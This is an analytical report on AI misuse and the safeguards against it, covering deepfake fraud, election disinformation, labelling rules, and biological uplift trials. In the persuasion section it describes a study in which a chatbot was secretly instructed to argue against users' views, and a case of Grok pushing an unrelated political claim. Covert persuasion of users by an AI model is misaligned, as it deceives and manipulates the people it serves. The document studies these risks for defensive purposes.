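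AI probably helps least with moving the money. A forged document may open an account, but launderers mainly need bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and people willing to lend their names. In Thailand, a 20-year-old suspect's wallet handled more than $122.5 million in ten months, according to INTERPOL. A bank or exchange that stops such a payment protects the victim whether or not the fraudsters used AI earlier.

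The theft of about US$25 million from the engineering firm Arup shows how the stages fit together. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected a trick until a faked video call removed the doubt. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had made the fakes from existing footage. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. A call to the finance chief's usual number would have exposed the fraud, and a bank might have saved most of the money by holding the early transfers for a day.

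### The promises made in London and Vienna

Ministers and representatives of 11 countries met in London in March 2024 for the first Global Fraud Summit. The UK government's *Global Fraud Summit Communiqué* (2024) has four parts: building international understanding and partnerships, helping the public, pursuing organised fraudsters, and keeping them away from the services they exploit.

The participants' firmest commitment was to share intelligence with INTERPOL, Europol and one another. They agreed only to "explore ways" to improve the recovery of stolen money across borders. They would also look into closer cooperation against countries that host fraud networks, "via sanctions or other mechanisms, as may be appropriate". AI appears once, in the last paragraph, as an example of how fraud is evolving.

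The communiqué contains no sums of money, deadlines or promised laws. A government could meet most of it by continuing what it was already doing. Singapore was the only South-East Asian participant, so the countries with the largest scam centres had made no commitments.

The next summit, in Vienna on 16 and 17 March 2026, was much larger. Lord Hanson, the British fraud minister, reported in Hansard (2026) that 115 countries were represented. He listed a UN call to action in which signatory states promise to intensify their efforts, a British initiative with allied governments and companies, and a new INTERPOL-led taskforce against the most harmful networks.

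According to INTERPOL (2026), 47 countries and organisations at the summit also made individual pledges, promising specific actions and reports on their progress. Some of these pledges are specific enough to check. Stop Scams UK, an industry group, promised results by 2027 from five partnerships in which companies in different sectors share data. "Results" is vague, but an outsider can at least count the partnerships. Progress reports would be a clear improvement on London if governments publish them and admit to missed targets.

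### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Unlike either summit's promises, the convention would bind the states that ratify it, but it needs 40 ratifications and is not yet in force. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories and three ratifications on 4 December 2026. The United States had not signed.

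The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three ratifying states as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. None opted out of the article on fraud. At three ratifications in a little over 13 months, the fortieth would come around 2040. The pace will probably quicken, since many states signed only in 2026 and national parliaments take time. Russia plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

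Several articles of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) would apply to a case like Arup's. The convention requires each state to make the acts involved in such a case crimes and to help other states investigate them.

| Article | What it covers | How it could apply to AI-enabled fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Forged electronic data meant to pass as authentic for legal purposes | Fake identity documents or contracts |
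| 13(c) | Deceiving someone through a computer system to take their property | A cloned voice or a faked video call |
| 17 | Laundering the proceeds | Moving stolen money through other people's accounts |
| 25 | Ordering quick preservation of data, for up to 90 days at a time | Saving call records before a company deletes them |
| 40 | Helping other states to gather evidence | Obtaining bank records from abroad |

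Article 13(c) goes further than the Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention, whose fraud article covers tampering with data or computer systems. The fraudsters at Arup deceived a person who then used the payment system normally, so nobody tampered with it. But most countries already punish such deception under ordinary fraud law, so faster cooperation may matter more than the new offence. The Budapest Convention already offers cooperation too, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026.

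The convention targets criminals and does not require AI developers to test a model or filter its output. A company could be liable for taking part in a fraud, but a developer would not be liable if customers misused its voice tool without its knowledge.

Tennant reports that critics fear authoritarian governments will use the treaty against opponents. Much of the worry is about the requirement that states help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A country that jails people for five years for insulting its president could ask another country for a critic's messages.

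Supporters can point to several protections in the convention. Article 6 rules out reading it as permission to suppress human rights. Article 24 requires police powers to be proportionate and subject to other conditions. A state may refuse a request for help if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. Ghada Waly, then director of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, called the convention a "vital tool" for fighting cybercrime together, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*.

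The state that receives a request decides whether to apply these protections. A democracy can refuse to hand over a dissident's messages, but two governments that jail dissidents can cooperate freely. An independent body to review these decisions would help, but states have not even agreed how far outside groups may take part in the convention's meetings.

Some governments already want to extend the treaty through a protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI, and a broader Russian one that covers extremism and the criminal use of AI. Britain replied that states should first show that neither the convention nor other international agreements cover the conduct. A separate offence of AI-enabled fraud looks unnecessary by that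 test, because Article 13(c) applies whatever technology the fraudster uses. China would also make providers of advertising, technical support and payment services potentially liable if they knew or should have known about a crime. That would fill a gap, but the "should have known" standard could push companies to monitor their customers intrusively.

### Raids and sanctions

Police have acted on a large scale without waiting for the convention.

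| Operation | Reported result | Link to a promise |
|---|---|---|
| INTERPOL's First Light, January to April 2026 | 5,811 arrests; $293 million intercepted | Weak: the series began in 2014 |
| Cambodian raids, July 2025 to October 2026 | 972 sites; 5,032 people charged and detained; over $300 million frozen | None to the London summit, which Cambodia did not attend |
| Chinese and Lao raids, October to December 2026 | 14 compounds closed; 226 arrests | Direct: an alliance that China launched in September 2026 |
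| Operation Blackout, by the FBI, Thai police and companies, reported in December 2026 | 45 scam centres affected | Fits the London promises, but no stated link |

Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) takes its figures from Cambodia's anti-scam commission. Xinhua's *Chinese, Lao police bust telecom fraud dens, arrest 226 suspects* (2026) uses figures from China's security ministry. Both governments want to look tough on fraud, and nobody independent has checked the totals, which may also overlap. China reports arresting and repatriating more than 20,000 suspects this year with help from Cambodia and other countries, and some of them may be among the 23,760 foreigners Cambodia says it deported. Some of the people deported may have been trafficked workers rather than willing criminals.

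The Lao raids have the clearest link to a commitment. China's alliance has 46 founding members and a stated aim of sharing intelligence, and Lao police acted on Chinese leads. But China had been running joint operations against scam gangs in Myanmar since 2023, so it might have organised similar raids without the alliance. The funding for First Light also predates the summits. China's security ministry funds the operations, which INTERPOL's *USD 257 million seized in global police crackdown against online scams* says have run since 2014.

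Police recover only a small part of what criminals take. INTERPOL cites an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group, that global losses are $442 billion a year. If that is roughly right, victims lost about $128 billion during First Light's three and a half months, and the operation intercepted about 0.2% of it. The share can be higher in a focused investigation. INTERPOL's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026) reports that $4.3 million was recovered, just under 10% of the more than $45 million lost in those cases.

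Arrests can also take a long time. In September 2025, Singaporean and Cambodian police raided a Phnom Penh gang over at least 528 frauds in which callers posed as Singaporean officials. The victims lost about S$53 million, or roughly S$100,000 each on average. Fourteen months later, Quek (2026) was still reporting new arrests in *Seventh fugitive arrested over links to Cambodia-based scam syndicate targeting Singaporeans*.

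The largest financial action against scam operators came through sanctions and the courts. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and its chairman, Chen Zhi, whom American prosecutors accused of running forced-labour scam compounds. The prosecutors also moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion, about 50 times what First Light intercepted in 2026. Prince Group denied wrongdoing. The sanctions fit a promise both governments had made at the London summit to explore such measures, but Britain had already sanctioned people linked to scam centres in December 2023, three months before the summit.

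Scam gangs can respond to pressure by moving to another country. Ghosh (2026), in *As Southeast Asia cracks down on scammers, a new base emerges*, points to a raid on a scam centre in Pakistan in which police detained 130 Malaysians. A fall in the number of compounds in Cambodia could therefore benefit Cambodia without doing much to protect people in the United States or Britain.

### Making banks and platforms pay

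Several countries have put duties on the companies whose services fraudsters use. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives receiving banks a reason to check more carefully who opens their accounts. Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to assess and reduce fraud in the content their users post.

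Singapore introduced a narrower scheme in December 2024. Banks and telecoms companies must compensate victims of certain phishing frauds if they neglected specified duties, such as sending transaction alerts. Australia passed a broader law in February 2025 that lets the government impose anti-scam duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, with fines of about A$50 million or more for serious breaches.

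Britain, Singapore and Australia had all begun work on these laws before the London summit, so the communiqué did not prompt them. Parliament passed the British refund law and the Online Safety Act in 2023, and Singapore and Australia were consulting on their plans before the end of that year. The summit may have helped the three governments exchange information.

Critics say refunds make customers less careful and lead banks to block legitimate payments. Britain tries to limit the first problem by letting banks refuse refunds to customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. The second is harder to avoid, because a bank that must pay for fraud but not for inconvenience will delay too many transfers. The British scheme also leaves out larger companies and transfers abroad, so it would not have helped a firm like Arup.

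### What the loss figures say

People in the United States reported $20.877 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up 26% on the year before, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The total includes internet crime other than fraud. Lord Hanson's statement puts the cost of fraud in Britain at over £14 billion a year, more than two-thirds of it from crime with some overseas link. The two figures aren't comparable, because the American one is a total of reported losses and the British one is an estimate of the cost to the economy.

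The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025.

| FBI figures for 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Average loss | about $20,700 | about $39,900 | |
| Investment fraud losses | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

The average AI-related loss was nearly twice the overall average. Investment fraud could explain much of the difference, because it tends to involve large sums and accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. AI may also make frauds more lucrative.

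The true total is probably higher. The FBI said that it may have understated the AI figures, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims who don't suspect that a voice was cloned won't mention AI in their complaints, so the most convincing fakes are the least likely to be counted. The count could also include some fraud committed without AI, because it covers complaints that refer to AI, such as those about an imaginary "AI trading system". Without a figure for 2024, this source doesn't show how fast AI-enabled fraud is growing.

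### Why a rise or a fall proves little

The United States and Australia both endorsed the London communiqué in March 2024. That year, losses reported to the FBI rose by 33%, while Australia's official total fell by 26%, to A$2.03 billion. These opposite results suggest that losses are a poor measure of compliance with the communiqué. Australia's new law can't explain the fall, because parliament didn't pass it until February 2025. The country's National Anti-Scam Centre is a more likely explanation, but it opened in July 2023, before the communiqué.

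Reported losses depend on how many victims report. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of complaints to the FBI rose by 17% and the average loss by about 7%, so most of the increase in reported losses came from extra complaints, which could reflect more crime or a greater willingness to report it. A successful refund rule could raise the official total, because victims have to report the fraud to get their money back. A few large cases can also distort the total. In 2024 one victim in Singapore lost S$125 million in cryptocurrency, more than a tenth of the country's scam losses that year.

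As with Larkfield's identity checks, a useful comparison needs a group that the measure did not affect, and has to allow for fraudsters who change their methods. For example, a country might make banks refund fraud victims for domestic transfers but not for transfers abroad, while a similar neighbour has no such rule.

| Losses | Year before the rule | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic transfers | £400 million | £320 million |
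| Transfers abroad | £100 million | £150 million |
| Total | £500 million | £470 million |

Domestic losses fell by £80 million, but total losses fell by only £30 million because some fraudsters evidently told their victims to send money abroad instead. In the neighbouring country, total losses grew by 10%. At that rate the first country would have lost £550 million, so the rule probably saved about £80 million in all, which matches the domestic fall only by coincidence. The estimate assumes that, without the rule, losses would have grown at the same rate in both countries. Several years of earlier data showing that their losses used to move together would make it stronger.

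Loss figures should also come from a survey of randomly chosen people, which would count victims who never reported the fraud to the police. Britain already runs a large crime survey that covers fraud, and it could add a question on whether the victim had heard or seen a convincing imitation of someone they knew. Many victims would still be unable to say whether AI had produced the imitation.

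## Disinformation: election pledges, labelling rules and measured influence

The effects of disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread to deceive, are harder to measure than those of fraud. Fraud victims usually notice that their money is gone, but someone who believes a fake video of a politician may never find out it was fake. No agency counts the votes such videos change, so there is no equivalent of the FBI's figures for fraud losses. Researchers have to infer the effects from counts of fakes, developers' reports and experiments on persuasion. Many of the promises concern whether AI-made content carries a label, which is easier to check.

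### Marking content and detecting it afterwards

A developer can mark content as its model produces it, by adding a provenance record to the file's metadata or a watermark to the content itself. A provenance record can show which tool made the file and when. Under C2PA, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and others developed, a digital signature reveals whether anyone has changed the file or the record since. Google's SynthID watermark, for example, slightly adjusts an image's pixels in a pattern that people don't notice but software can recognise.

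Metadata and watermarks can both fail in ordinary use. A screenshot copies the picture without its metadata, and platforms often strip metadata from uploads. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing, or running the image through a second model, may destroy it. Some tools add no mark. Users of an open-weight image generator can turn the marking off, which took a trivial change to the code in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

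Detection after the fact doesn't need the toolmaker's cooperation. Journalists look for impossible shadows or trace a clip to its first appearance, and platforms run classifiers trained on real and generated examples. The classifiers tend to do worse on new generators, and compression can hide the traces they rely on. A false alarm also gives a politician an excuse to dismiss genuine footage. Short texts contain too few clues for anyone to tell reliably who or what wrote them.

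Suppose a platform receives 1,000 fake videos, of which 700 come from tools that add marks. If half of those marks survive editing and uploading, and the platform reads 80% of the remaining marks and displays a label for each, viewers see labels on 280 videos. But people who want to deceive can choose tools that don't add marks. If only 100 of the videos start out with a mark, viewers see labels on 40, and they may take the missing label on the other 960 as a sign that those are real.

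### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies promised "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections, as PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported. They had seen two recent warnings: the fake Biden call in New Hampshire and, according to OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), an audio clip in which a leading candidate in Slovakia's 2023 election seemed to talk about rigging the vote.

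The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) has eight commitments on convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake candidates or election officials, or that mislead people about how to vote. It leaves out text, which many influence operations rely on, and models meant mainly for research or business customers. The companies committed to "working toward" attaching machine-readable marks and "seeking to" detect deceptive content on their platforms, so a company that tried and failed would still have met the commitment. The commitments ran only "through 2024", so they did not apply to the American midterm elections of 2026.

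A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the signatories, by then 27, had reported about their progress. They had three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center.

| Opportunity to report | Share of the 27 companies that did |
|---|---|
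| Senator Warner's letter, May 2024 | 85% |
| Accord's website, September 2024 | Less than half |
| Brennan Center's request, December 2024 | 44% (12 companies) |

Across the three rounds, the companies that responded addressed an average of 66% of the commitments. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded every time. Some companies reported specific actions, such as Google's €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe what they had done.

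These rates measure reporting, which was one of the eight commitments. They are much weaker evidence of compliance with the other seven, because the reviewers accepted the companies' claims as truthful, as the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains. The scores for the White House pledges, which also included one on marking AI-made audio and images, had the same weakness. The Brennan Center suggests that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, which would at least stop each company from choosing its own auditor.

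In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that it had tested the labels by putting 516 AI-made posts on several large platforms. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. The margin of sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the posts were not a random selection of what people see. Platforms would probably label even fewer posts if someone removed the marks before posting.

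### European rules on labels and platforms

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes labelling a legal duty. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must add machine-readable marks. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use those systems, must visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI-made text on matters of public interest.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July, but Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* (2026) points out that the amendment gave Article 50 only one extension, for marking output from systems that were already available.

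| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made audio, images, video and text | Providers of systems launched since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marks | Providers of systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Visible disclosure of deepfakes and some public-interest text | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

The marking duty has therefore covered the older systems, including many of the most popular ones, for only a few days, and there is no compliance record yet. The maximum fines are the same as for the act's rules on general-purpose models.

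A voluntary code describes how to comply with the labelling rules. The European Commission announced it in June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code* explains that the code uses "will" for measures that signatories must take and "encouraged" for optional ones, and that authorities will monitor compliance with the required measures. This makes compliance easier to check than under the Munich accord.

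The act's labelling rules will do more to inform people about honest uses of AI than to stop malicious ones. A private person who makes a deepfake for no professional purpose is not a deployer, and a foreign intelligence service will not label its own deepfakes. The providers' marks could expose either, but only if they use a tool whose maker complies and leave the mark intact.

The EU's separate code on disinformation covers the platforms that spread the content. Companies first signed it in 2018. In a stronger 2022 version, signatories promised to cut off advertising money for disinformation, act against fake accounts, support fact-checkers and give data to researchers. X left in 2023. Since July 2025 the code has had a formal role under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Signing remains voluntary, but the largest signatories have to pay for an independent audit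 of how well they keep their commitments.

Companies can still choose which commitments to make under the code. In January 2025, shortly before the code gained that role, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos. A company that drops commitments can therefore still pass an audit of those that remain. The law itself gives the Commission more leverage, and it applies to X regardless of what X commits to. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which outsiders need to count fakes and measure how far they spread.

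### Who watches for foreign operations

Since 2018, G7 members have shared information about foreign interference through the Rapid Response Mechanism, which Canada coordinates. At the Apulia summit in June 2024, the leaders asked their ministers to add a framework by the end of that year for joint responses, including public exposure of foreign operations. The deadline makes this more specific than most G7 promises, but a framework is of little use unless members employ people who can recognise and trace an operation.

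In October 2024, a video spread online that seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots cast for Donald Trump. County officials quickly called it a fake, and a day after it appeared, the FBI and two other agencies attributed it to Russian operatives. The video seems to have used actors rather than AI, so watermarking AI output would not have exposed it.

The Trump administration has since closed or reduced most of these units. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the cybersecurity agency CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed a State Department office that had taken over the work of the Global Engagement Center, whose authority Congress had let expire. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced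 cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

The administration's main reason was free speech. Rubio accused the State Department office of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans, and Bondi wrote of ending the risk that officials would abuse their powers. The concern had some basis, since the Global Engagement Center had given money to a British group that rated several conservative American news sites as risky for advertisers, although the grant was for work abroad. When officials point out a foreign post to a platform, they may also affect Americans who sincerely repeat the same claim.

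This is a good argument for stopping officials from pressing platforms to remove posts, but a weak one for stopping them from telling the public who made the Bucks County video, because that statement removed nothing and gave voters more information. The closures also make the later record harder to interpret, because if the government exposes fewer operations after 2025, the cause could be fewer operations or fewer people looking for them.

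### Counts of AI-made content in elections

The 2024 elections produced fewer deceptive fakes than many people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of AI use in those elections from a *WIRED* database and judged that half involved no intent to deceive. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around major elections. But fact-checkers review only a small part of what people post, and they may miss the best fakes and most AI-written text.

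The New Hampshire call was one of the few cases in which investigators found the person responsible. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid for the call, which reached thousands of people, and said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under caller ID rules, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

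AI-generated political ads were common by the 2026 midterms. Franz and Ridout (2026) published their count in early October in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Later that month, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) put the number of ads at more than 200. Spending eventually reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That implies a 2024 total of about $60,000 at most, so even modest spending in 2026 would have been a large relative increase. Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the ads.

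These totals include uses of AI that deceive nobody, such as drawing a cartoon of an opponent, as well as uses that may deceive, such as putting invented words in the opponent's mouth, so they are not counts of disinformation. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, so viewers often had no help in telling the difference. No federal law required disclosure, and state laws vary.

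Election results alone don't show whether fakes changed votes, because we don't know how people would have voted without encountering them. The Republicans suffered heavy losses, as the president's party usually does in midterms. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas, but he might have won by more without the fakes. The Slovak candidate in the 2023 audio clip lost, though the clip may not have been the reason.

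Developers can detect some covert operations from activity on their own systems. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations and networks that year, and had found none that used its models to build a large, lasting audience. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used its model to run more than 100 fake political personas, including to decide when each should comment on, like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. These reports are useful because few outsiders could have produced them, but they cover only operations that the companies caught, and would not include one that ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

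### What the persuasion experiments found

The fakes seemed to have little effect on elections, but researchers were finding in experiments that chatbots could change people's minds. Two large projects on this appeared in leading journals in December 2025.

In the larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Chatbots that argued for the statement raised agreement by about 9 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up with one model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

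Models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Models that concentrated on information were 27% more persuasive than models given only a basic instruction to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which suggests that fears about personalised propaganda have focused on the wrong thing. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to emphasise information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

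The other project tested persuasion during real campaigns. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and gave each a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Nature* press release, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points. The chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. About a third of the shift lasted for weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

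Later work suggests AI is even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. Its advantage came from writing more, with 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) gave participants a chance to sign petitions and found that the effects extend beyond opinions to actions.

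### Why the effect shrinks outside the experiment

All these experiments guarantee that a person pays attention to a political argument for several minutes, but a propagandist has to win that attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that guarantee. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, after which some had one openly persuasive conversation.

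| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

A shift of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny compared with how widely people's answers vary, and the one-point change in support could easily be chance. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even users who heard the argument changed their views little, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained case.

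The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If 40% of that effect lasted, as in the British experiments, it would still be about four times as large as the covert effect. The choice of issue favours the covert effect, because few Americans have firm views on basic income. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

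The same reasoning shows how a persuasive technology can leave an election almost unchanged. Suppose a campaign draws 1% of four million voters, or 40,000 people, into an open conversation. If 21% of them changed their vote, which is generous because people hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income, the campaign would gain 8,400 votes. If 40% of that effect lasted until polling day, the gain would be 3,360 votes, less than 0.1% of the total and too small for an opinion poll to detect. The other side might cancel some of it with its own chatbot. The remaining gain could still decide a very close election, such as the 2000 presidential race, which George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

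Reach is therefore a better target for guardrails than persuasive skill. Skill is already easy to obtain, since Hackenburg and Tappin's team made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose its best replies. This gives some support to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk. An influence operation needs accounts, advertising and an audience, all of which platforms can restrict without judging whether AI wrote the message.

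The companies that run popular chatbots already have the audience. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That attempt was so clumsy that users noticed at once. Users of even the restrained chatbot in the eight-week experiment found it more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

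Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. An auditor could ask each major chatbot the same few hundred questions every week and publish any sudden change in its political answers. Because chatbots increasingly adapt to their users, the auditor would also need test accounts with different histories, including some that never mention politics.

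## Chemical and biological weapons: uplift trials, treaties and DNA screening

Terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons are too rare for anyone to judge a safeguard by counting them. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. Researchers instead measure uplift by giving one group a model and another only the internet, and setting both the same harmless task.

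### What an uplift trial measures

If p₁ is the success rate of people with a model and p₀ is the rate of people without it, then

uplift = p₁ − p₀.

Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so that on average the groups differ only in whether they have the model. The ratio p₁ ÷ p₀ can be large even when the difference is small. If a model raises the success rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the uplift is only 0.1 percentage points, but twice as many attackers succeed. A trial with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss this increase, because it would probably record no successes in either group.

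The first large public trials compared written plans. In January 2024 OpenAI reported on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. A RAND exercise published that month also found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. However, a written plan is weak evidence of whether its author could carry it out.

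### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

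In the trial, 77 people had access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial measured the models' capabilities rather than the help a member of the public could get from them. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

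The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without:

4/77 − 5/76 = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points.

The standard error of this difference is

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 3.8 points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7.5 points either way, from −8.8 to +6.1. Hong and colleagues used a method that works better when successes are few, and got −9.9 to +6.9.

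The trial therefore counts against a very large effect, but it does not exclude an uplift of five points, or of nearly seven, which would have doubled the internet group's success rate. It is also consistent with the models having made people less successful. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 21.6 points, and the specialists and practised forecasters they consulted had expected a difference of 15 points. Because so few people finished, the trial had much less power than planned. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

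The secondary results were more favourable to the models. Among people with models, 69% succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It suggests that models helped people more with starting and making progress than with finishing.

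### Why models do better on tests than novices do in laboratories

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Language models also make novices much better at biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

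Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help available. Uplift could therefore rise as people become more practised with models, even if the models do not improve. The result is limited because only ten people answered all the written questions, and the participants knew whether they had a model.

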